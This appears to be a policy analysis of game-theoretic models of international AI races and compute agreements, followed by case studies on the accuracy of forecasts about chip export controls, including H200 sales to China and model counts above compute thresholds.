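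Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance may be more stable than one in which the chips themselves block forbidden work. If a bloc breaks a verification agreement, its rival can respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips. When chips block the work, a bloc that secretly unlocks its own has longer to build a lead, because its rival's chips stay locked. But verification alone leaves both sides with a large stock of usable chips, so a collapse could start a very fast race.

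The chance of winning that a defector needs also depends on the payoff of 0 for losing. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat without destruction by AI is worth half as much as the agreement, the defector needs only a 61 per cent chance of winning, because it loses less if it fails.

Joining is a similar decision, except that one bloc may already be well ahead. At the same values, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would get 1.08 by staying out, and a laggard with a 20 per cent chance would get 0.27. Aarne and Petrie think such a leader might still join. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader. The laggard can offer concessions because it gains from any agreement worth more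 than 0.27 to it.

### More competitors and more information

In an earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the risk of catastrophe depends on how the competitors behave. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, in which case every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets between 0 and 1, depending on how hostile the teams are to one another.

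Armstrong and colleagues find the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own level, under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to teams that are as hostile as the model allows, with capability capped at 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
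| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. The extra risk a team takes matters only if it wins.

Public knowledge of every team's capability is also dangerous, because the leading team then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. When hostility between teams is at its maximum, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. It might take more care if it didn't know how close its rival was.

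As an exception to the rule about numbers, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With half the hostility and an upper limit of 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

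Better information makes an agreement more stable in the hardware game. This need not conflict with the race model's result about knowledge, because the two models concern different information. Inspectors in the hardware game learn whether a rival is complying, whereas teams in the race learn how capable their rivals are. An agreement could provide the first kind of information without the second if its monitoring revealed only that a run was below the limit. On this view, a public register of every developer's compute would be riskier because it would show rivals how close they were.

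Later models change who bears the risk and what competitors can do about it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race through a series of steps, and those that work safely move more slowly and pay more. The harm from unsafe work falls only on the developer that did it. The model therefore fits an accident that ruins one company better than a loss of control that harms everyone.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how fast laboratories would develop AI when they share a risk. In an illustrative calculation, three racing laboratories pass through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research spending would stretch it to 69 months. Restraint by one laboratory does not slow the race at all, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are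 more of them, provided that adding laboratories does not itself change the total hazard at a given level of research.

Gan's result is a reason for caution about the voluntary pauses of 2026. Removing a paused developer's chips from a model shows how much compute remains in use, but not whether rivals would change their own speed. In Gan's model they do not, so any large effect would have to come from a common rule.

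### When catastrophe is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as no worse than victory by the most hostile rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse. In its model, two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and develop it more slowly with no risk. A safe win is worth 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which has no upper limit.

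Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds. The table shows the results of their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the last column, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| World | What the states do | Values of C, equal states | Values of C, clear leader |
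|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The same government could therefore keep an agreement or break it, depending on its position in the race. When C is 3, two equal states would pause if each trusted the other. If one state had a clear lead, it would pause even without that trust, and the other would race.

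Doubling the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence lowers the two boundaries for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure cutting corners will win the race has less reason to do it.

The laggard is the reluctant party in Roussel and colleagues' model, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's hardware game it is the leader. This is because an agreement has different effects in the two models. Aarne and Petrie assume that it preserves a rough balance of power, so a leader gives up a likely victory by joining. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race continues more slowly during a pause and the leader will probably still win, so the laggard has more reason to break the pause. Making losing less terrible also has opposite effects in the two models. It makes defection more attractive in the hardware game, because it improves only the outcome of a race,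 but it makes a pause easier in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the eventual loser of a safe race benefits too.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost of catastrophe (C) as high, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and official action since 2023. This evidence is weak support for a particular value of C. One of their examples, the American executive order of 2023, has been revoked, and opinion polls don't measure what a president would risk. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

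Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also modelled the race between states. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes the returns states earn from AI before anyone wins, and their beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate during the race and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

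*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from human participants to that from mathematical models. Its finding that falling behind drives unsafe development fits the laggard's behaviour in the Subversion world, though the participants were not governments.

### Superpowers race and middle powers depend on the winner

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) extends this reasoning to countries that have little chance of winning. It assumes from the start that governments do not create an agreement capable of preventing dangerous AI. This assumption fixes the most important divergence, and the paper derives from it what each state would do.

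Some argue that once AI can do the main work of AI research, the actor whose AI is best at research will also advance fastest in every other strategic technology, including weapons. Its lead will grow until no rival can resist that actor. Superpowers will race to reach that point first, and one that sees it is about to lose may attack the leader's AI programme while it still can. On this view, the race therefore ends in permanent dominance by one power, a major war, or a loss of control over AI.

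Middle powers can't compete in this race and probably can't stop it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or equipment, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but they would struggle to define exactly what would trigger an attack, and they would have no milder step to take first.

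The remaining option, called the Vassal's Wager, is for a middle power to ally itself with one superpower. The wager succeeds only if that superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If, for illustration, the superpower has a 60 per cent chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the other conditions once the earlier ones are met, the wager has about a 31 per cent chance of success.

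The argument depends heavily on the premise that access to AI will outweigh every other source of power. The leader's advantage can keep growing only if rivals cannot copy its work. Sullivan and Feldman, in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treat that condition as an open question, since a follower might catch up through espionage, leaked models or distillation. They also think that a narrow lead could be decisive if AI progresses to superintelligence, but that spreading AI through the economy matters more if progress is limited and uneven.

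Supplier countries' leverage also depends on how long the race lasts. Suppose the superpowers need five years to replace Taiwanese chips and Dutch equipment. The countries that supply them would keep their leverage throughout a three-year race but lose it halfway through a ten-year one. The paper's estimate of "a handful of years" therefore supports its conclusion only if the race is fairly long, whereas the fast progress it focuses on would make the race short.

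Other resources clearly matter at present. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes how the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to obtain advanced American models and a place in the American data centre network. It calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Forethought suggests that middle powers could keep leverage by building factories, robots and semiconductors, which AI needs to be useful, and by maintaining nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful, noting that such hopes may fail if AI development keeps requiring enormous amounts of compute and capital and AI begins to improve itself.

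The premise is about a world in which AI has already automated its own research, so the Emirati example can't refute it. But the example shows that a modeller shouldn't apply the premise to the years before then, when middle powers are still choosing whom to join and on what terms.

The premise that superpowers will race also assumes that they want the same prize. Leicht points out in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that winning could mean economic rather than military supremacy. A government with that aim would want to sell as much AI as possible abroad, so it would find strict controls less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States become better able to withstand whatever AI its adversaries develop, instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

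Role-playing exercises give some support to the prediction that a losing superpower will attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in the game Intelligence Rising, states that were behind frequently started a conflict to prevent a rival from locking in its dominance. But players lose nothing real in a war, so they may start one more readily than a government would.

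In a follow-up that Eva B introduced on the forum LessWrong, the same authors drop the assumption that no agreement forms and recommend that middle powers bind themselves to a treaty against superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers. This is a large change from the first paper, because it requires middle powers that can do little separately to gain enough leverage by acting together.

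### Plan A as a bargain

The AI Futures Project's Plan A starts with a deal between the United States and China. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a shared interest doesn't guarantee a bargain both sides would accept. The two governments could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead afterwards. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Beijing might welcome but Washington would probably reject. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

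Each of the two games models one side of this problem. In the hardware game, a strong leader has a reason to refuse an agreement that evens out the balance of power. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause that leaves the leader in front tempts the laggard to race.

A compromise may still exist. Suppose the agreement is worth 2 and the two sides can divide that however they like. In the earlier example, the leader would need more than 1.08 and the laggard more than 0.27, so many divisions would satisfy both. But if both valued winning at 2, and the leader thought it had an 80 per cent chance while the laggard thought the chances were even, the leader would need more than 1.44 and the laggard more than 0.90. That is more than 2 in total, so no division could satisfy both. Chip inspections wouldn't solve this, because the disagreement is about who would win a race.

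Friedman adds that Beijing might fully understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry under its own control to a stronger one that foreigners can inspect. In the game, this would make the agreement worth less to China. An agreement worth 0.5 would still be enough if China expected only a 20 per cent chance of winning, but not if it expected an even chance, which would be worth 0.68.

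A LessWrong critic of the AI Futures Project doubts that China will expect to lose. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, is unsure whether it will grow, and notes that China leads in batteries, robots and electricity production. A co-author of the plan replied that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind benefits more from one.

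The critic accepted this reply, and the hardware game partly supports it. If both sides have equal chances of winning and winning is worth 1.5, each would get 0.68 from a race and 1 from the agreement, so both would join. The reply is weaker if each government believes it is pulling ahead.

The same critic argues that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, Chinese and American regulators disagree in 2031 about an AI that could keep learning on the job, and the two presidents argue until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban. Countries usually sign agreements to replace this kind of confrontation with rules. Without rules, a government can't judge the value of joining, because it doesn't know which research the other side might later force it to give up. The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought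 even a loose arrangement with transparent research would improve on the present. The critic answered that the looseness would discourage governments from signing.

Both critics also question the plan's method of deterring cheating, which is for each country to put data centres where the other could destroy them. Friedman's examples are Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If one economy depended much less on AI than the other, its government might gain by destroying both sides' chips. Friedman warns that a false alarm could also prompt one side to strike first, since the data centres, unlike nuclear submarines, couldn't survive an attack. The LessWrong critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who disagree with each other, to tell them that AI had become dangerous.

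Friedman also doubts that either government would keep the same payoffs for long. A US president who wanted the deal might be unable to deliver it, because Congress controls spending, companies own the data centres and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. The next president might not want the deal. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse.

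According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Spread evenly, that is a little over 6 per cent a year. But if governments leave when their incentives change, the risk would cluster around elections, breakthroughs and shifts in who is ahead. An annual risk of 3 per cent in eight quiet years and about 18.5 per cent in two crisis years would produce the same ten-year figure.

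## How divergence affects forecast accuracy

Nobody can yet check the estimate that Plan A has a 48 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years, because the United States and China have not signed any such agreement. Forecasts about existing controls are easier to test. They can fail because the forecaster got a number wrong, the rule changed, or someone did not behave as the forecaster assumed.

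### How three errors combine

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many large AI models will meet a law's safety requirements in two years. She expects 100 large models, thinks the law will cover 80 per cent of them and assumes that their developers will all comply, so she forecasts 80. Two years later there are 120 large models, but legislators have narrowed the law to cover only half of them, and developers bring only 70 per cent of those into compliance. The true figure is 42.

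She counted too few models, used an outdated version of the law, and was wrong about who would follow it. Only the last error concerns divergence, and a better model of developers' behaviour would not have corrected the other two. The errors can also cancel out. If there had been 230 large models instead of 120, about 80 would have met the requirements and her forecast would have looked correct. A forecaster therefore learns little from a correct total unless she also checks the estimates behind it.

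### A chip sale that needs two governments

The Brier score measures the error in a probability. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Scorers average the results over many questions.

Suppose a chip sale needs approval from both the American and Chinese governments. One forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the United States will permit the sale and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that China will accept. She therefore puts the chance of the sale going ahead at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Another forecaster ignores China's decision and puts it at 80 per cent.

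| Forecast | Probability of a sale | Score if no sale follows | Score if the sale happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| United States only | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The forecaster who ignored China gets a much better score if the sale goes ahead, although she left out a government that could have stopped it. One result therefore can't show which method is better. Over many similar cases, the forecast closer to the true chance will have the better (lower) average score. Including China helps if the true chance of a sale is below 60 per cent, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the American probability of 80 per cent is right, including China at 50 per cent helps only when its true chance of accepting is below 75 per cent.

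A poor estimate of how the second government will respond can make a forecast less accurate than leaving that government out. Suppose the first government has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a sale, and China would then accept 60 per cent of the time. The true chance of a sale is 48 per cent. A forecaster who ignored China would forecast 80 per cent, which is 32 points too high, but one who gave China only a 10 per cent chance of accepting would forecast 8 per cent, which is 40 points too low.

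This danger grows with the number of actors, because each extra consent required lowers the combined probability. If six decisions must all go the right way and a forecaster gives each an 80 per cent chance, the combined probability is 26 per cent. If the true chance of each is 95 per cent, it should be 74 per cent. Adding actors therefore improves a forecast only when the forecaster estimates their probabilities well.

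### H200 sales in 2026

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China needed the agreement of both the American and Chinese governments. *Where will China get its compute in 2026?* put China's lawful imports for the year at 230,000 B300-equivalents, about 60 per cent of the compute China would add, with a 90 per cent interval of 0 to 300,000. An H200 has about 26 per cent of a B300's processing power as American export rules measure it, so the central figure equals roughly 870,000 H200s. IAPS had estimated that the American rule of January 2026 would allow about 890,000. The central forecast therefore came close to assuming that China would take everything the United States permitted.

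IAPS's figure was a good forecast of American policy. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The match is partly luck, since the approvals include AMD chips and officials could have approved more or fewer by that date.

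Few of these chips reached China. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers it hoped to start shipping H200s by mid-February and expected initial orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips, although Beijing had not approved any purchases (Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, 2025). In January Chinese customs officers were told to block the chips, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter. On 22 April the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a Senate hearing that Nvidia had sold none to China. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that "very few" had been shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

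ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200 chips each, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. A source told Reuters that by November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about that many, but some 600,000 more chips were waiting in Hong Kong (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

| Stage in 2026 | H200s or comparable chips | B300-equivalents |
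|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD apply to sell (applications decided by May) | Over 3.4 million | Over 900,000 |
| The United States approves (by 11 May) | 880,000 | 232,000 |
| Chips wait in Hong Kong (November) | 600,000 | 158,000 |
| China may approve (press report, July) | Under 200,000 | Under 53,000 |
| ByteDance and Tencent receive (by August) | 20,000 | 5,000 |

Lutnick blamed the Chinese government, which he said wanted its companies to invest in domestic chips. He had an incentive to blame Beijing, and The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* cites sources who described disagreements over terms in both countries. But the Hong Kong stockpile supports his account, because those chips had already left Nvidia's factories and were awaiting China's permission.

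Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA. That is more than $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, while Nvidia was reportedly charging $27,000 for the chip alone. But Chinese regulators made the decision on imports, and they wanted to protect domestic chipmakers. A forecaster who treated China as one actor and judged its intentions from company orders would have overlooked this and expected large imports.

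Even when both governments were willing to allow some sales, their conditions could also conflict. Jordamøn writes that the American terms required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases for operations abroad. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) similarly reports that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Multiplying the two governments' separate chances of approving sales would miss this conflict, so the forecaster needs to estimate the chance that both will accept the same terms.

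### What counts as an import

The score for the H200 forecast depends on whether one counts the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong. If five companies have received 10,000 chips each, mainland imports come to about 13,000 B300-equivalents, or 6 per cent of the forecast. Adding the whole Hong Kong stockpile raises the total to about 171,000, or three-quarters of the forecast. Chinese regulators have told companies they may use H200s in Hong Kong, but Goel reports that power and data centre space there are limited. Counting the entire stockpile would therefore overstate the compute China has gained.

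The forecast share also depends on whether Hong Kong is counted. If lawful imports of 230,000 were 60 per cent of the total, the forecast implied about 153,000 from China's other sources. If those sources supplied that amount, lawful imports would account for 8 per cent of new compute counting only the mainland, and 53 per cent with Hong Kong included.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that completed sales were low. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, though Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says the revenue may include other Hopper products. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost about $16 billion at that price, so most of them can't have been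 sold that quarter.

The wording of a question can reverse the scores in the earlier example. The answer to whether Nvidia will sell any H200s to China in 2026 is yes, so the forecaster who ignored China scores 0.04 and the one who included it scores 0.36. The answer to whether more than 100,000 will lawfully enter the mainland in 2026 is probably no, which would change the scores to 0.64 and 0.16. A forecaster would normally give the second outcome a lower probability, but readers of a published forecast of "H200 sales" might not be able to tell which outcome it covers.

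### Two outcomes and one median

The 90 per cent interval for lawful imports starts at zero, so it contains the result on either count. It is also wide enough to contain almost any outcome short of unrestricted sales, so one result inside it is weak evidence that the forecaster judged the uncertainty well.

The median is less useful because there were two likely outcomes, one near zero and the other near the American limit. Suppose a forecaster gives China a 60 per cent chance of letting in nearly everything the United States allows and a 40 per cent chance of letting in almost nothing. Her median will be close to the limit, but if she lowers the 60 per cent to 40, it falls almost to zero. A small change in that probability can therefore move the median by more than 200,000 B300-equivalents. It would be clearer to publish the probability that China approves large imports, with a separate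 estimate of their size if it does.

Evidence from 2025 suggested that Beijing might refuse. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20 chips, which the American government had approved. Chinese authorities then directed companies to stop buying them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. One refusal is too little evidence to calculate a probability, but it was a reason not to treat American approval as the main obstacle.

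A forecaster could correctly predict low sales for the wrong reason. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that the American rule would probably block most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully. Sales were low, but American officials had approved about 880,000 chips, and China held sales back. If Beijing changed its policy, a forecaster who relied on the Council's argument would be slow to notice that large imports had become possible.

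Nvidia then made a separate decision to stop shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, which its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November without giving a reason. Three days later the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he did not expect the policy allowing the sales to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. A forecast for 2027 that included both governments but not Nvidia could therefore be wrong too.

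### A threshold that outlived its rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which set up three tiers of countries for licensing advanced chip exports and placed requirements on "controlled models", those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning published their forecast on 24 April 2025 and used the Framework as one of two reasons to count models above a threshold. Jordamøn notes that the Trump administration rescinded the Framework in May.

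Kumar and Manning's forecast of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 can still turn out to be right, but the Framework will control none of them because the government abandoned it. Kumar and Manning had warned that they were not counting regulated models and that officials could move the threshold. Their interval reflected uncertainty about compute, and they did not estimate the chance that the government would abandon the rule.

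Modelling the actors separately would not have prevented this error. The Framework already treated countries differently, and a modeller could have assigned every country to the correct tier and estimated smuggling into each, but the model would still have described a rule that no longer existed. A model has to include the chance that a rule survives separately from the chance that actors follow it.

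The chance that a rule stays in force falls quickly over a long forecast. If, for illustration, an American export rule had a 30 per cent chance each year of being withdrawn or replaced, it would have about a 27 per cent chance of lasting from April 2025 to the end of 2028. Washington's record makes frequent changes plausible. The US government tightened its chip controls repeatedly after 2022, dropped the Diffusion Framework in 2025, opened the way for H200 sales that December and restricted rented compute in November 2026.

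A forecaster should also avoid averaging the outcomes with and without repeal into one number. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 models above 10^26 FLOP. With a 50 per cent chance of repeal, the average number of controlled models would be 12, but the actual number would be either zero or around 24.

The count became somewhat useful again when California adopted the same threshold, because a modeller could keep the forecast of large models and replace the Framework's requirements with California's disclosure duties. This would have been harder if the original work had produced only a total number of controlled models.

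Changing a rule can also change how other actors behave. Jordamøn argues that repeated American reversals taught Chinese planners not to depend on American chips, so Beijing had already committed to domestic replacements when Washington relaxed its policy. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, and Khan and colleagues expected China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not it could buy H200s. If Jordamøn is right, a forecaster who changes the American rule in a model also has to revise the probability that China will accept the chips.

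### ChinaTalk's revised estimate

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. In November it put the share at about a fifth. Tracked capacity at the Malaysian and Indonesian sites with probable Chinese tenants grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, which suggests that the lower estimate doesn't reflect a drop in renting by Chinese companies.

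ChinaTalk attributes the new figure to a new model of Chinese compute. From a rough calculation, its estimate of the total appears to have changed much more than its estimate of the amount rented. In April two ChinaTalk analyses, one based on supply and the other on demand, put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If the rented share referred to this total, China was renting at least 930,000. In November ChinaTalk estimated that China rented about 1.2 million in clusters suitable for frontier training. If this was nearly all the rented compute, a share of one-fifth implies a total of about 6 million.

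Some of that increase is real, because China acquired more chips. How much is real depends on how fast China's compute grew and on whether the April total describes April or the end of 2025. The table shows what the rented share would have been in November if the old total had changed only through growth and China was renting 1.2 million.

| Yearly growth in China's compute | If 2.8 million was the total in April | If 2.8 million was the total at the end of 2025 |
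|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 34% | 30% |
| 2.25-fold | 27% | 21% |

If growth was slow, almost the whole fall to 20 per cent would have to come from the new model, but if growth was fast from the end of 2025, real changes could explain nearly all of it. ChinaTalk could separate the two effects by running the new model on the April data. The difference between that result and the original April estimate would come from the change in method, and the difference from the November estimate would be the real change.

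The close agreement between the two April estimates might have made the total look more certain than it was. ChinaTalk said at the time that it was confident only to within an order of magnitude, and doubling the total is well within that limit. Nobody has published the actual figure, so neither the April nor the November estimates can be scored against it.

Revising the rented share from one-third to one-fifth shortens the delay expected from the November rental rule. If the rule stops 57 per cent of rented compute and China's compute would otherwise grow 1.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, the delay falls from about six months to about three and a half. But ChinaTalk's model of the rule covers only compute in large clusters and still uses a rented share of one-third for it, so switching to one-fifth in every calculation would introduce a new error.

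Another forecast about leasing may fail because of the rule itself. According to ChinaTalk, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted before the rule appeared that large Chinese cloud companies would double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. If leasing falls instead, the original estimate of demand could still have been sound.

### Kumar and Manning's early results

Kumar and Manning's forecast of model counts is easier to score because it gives intervals for each year. They estimated that developers had released 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's data showed 24. This comparison is a useful check because they did not fit the main trends to 2024 data, but it is not fully independent, since they set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

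| Models released by | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |

Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI counts up to April 2025, when about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Developers had released six of the 30 in the previous two months. At that rate, there would have been about 55 by the end of the year. The two above 10^26 had both appeared since the start of 2025, a pace that would give about seven by December. Both projections fall inside the forecast intervals, but they extrapolate from a few months of releases.

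A proper test of a forecast for the end of 2025 or 2026 needs to count every model released by that date, including those Epoch AI adds to its database later. Kumar and Manning note that the database lags releases by a few months, so a count of that year's models taken in November 2026 would be too low even for the year so far. Missing estimates of training compute would lower the count further.

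Their check against earlier years also deserves some caution. It compared 24 historical counts with the model's 90 per cent intervals, and every count fell inside. Four of these were trivial, because the model predicted zero with no uncertainty and the actual count was zero. If the other 20 were independent and the intervals were exactly right, the chance of no misses would be only about 12 per cent. The counts are not independent, since one busy year affects several of them, so the result doesn't prove that the intervals are too wide, but intervals that were too wide could easily have produced it.

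A forecast of the model count at the end of 2028 could be accurate even if its single-regime assumption is wrong, because more American releases than expected could offset fewer Chinese ones. Testing the assumption would require comparing forecasts with results for each bloc, or for the models that each law covers.

### Testing whether separate actors help

*AI 2027* made predictions about separate actors. In its story, China starts gathering its compute into one project in 2026, but press reports late that year gave no sign of such a project, though it could be secret. This assumption helped reduce a fivefold American advantage in compute to less than twofold between the largest projects. A forecast of total world compute would have avoided this mistake because it would not have covered how China organised its companies.

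*AI 2027* is a scenario, so its prediction about China has no probability to score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on American and non-American training runs comes closer to testing how modelling divergence affects accuracy, because it separates the actors. A full test would also need a forecast of the same training runs from someone who did not separate the actors.

None of the forecasts discussed so far includes such a controlled comparison, so there is no measurement of how much accuracy a forecaster gains by modelling actors separately. The H200 case suggests that leaving out an important government can cause a large error, but it is a single case that was easy to recognise afterwards.

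A fair comparison would give two similar groups of forecasters the same questions and the same information on the same day. One group would assume that everyone followed the stated rule, and the other would estimate each actor's decision. The closer the groups' answers are, the more questions the comparison needs. If the true chance of each event is 40 per cent, and the groups answer 40 and 80 per cent, the average difference in Brier scores would reach twice its standard error after about 24 independent questions. If they answer 40 and 50 per cent, it would take about 380.

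Few questions about compute controls are independent of one another. A forecaster could write 24 questions about H200 sales, covering different companies and months, but Beijing's decision would settle most of them at once. Many other questions depend on policies that governments may never adopt.

Forecasters can learn more from each case by scoring the steps as well as the result. In the chip-sale example, the forecaster who included both governments gave American permission an 80 per cent chance. The United States did permit H200 sales, so that step scores 0.04. If her 50 per cent for China referred to large imports into the mainland, and Beijing keeps blocking them until the end of 2026, that step scores 0.25. From these scores, she would know to work on her estimate of China before changing her estimate of the United States. She could not score a third estimate, of whether Nvidia would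 ship the chips once both governments had agreed to large imports, because that condition would never have been met.
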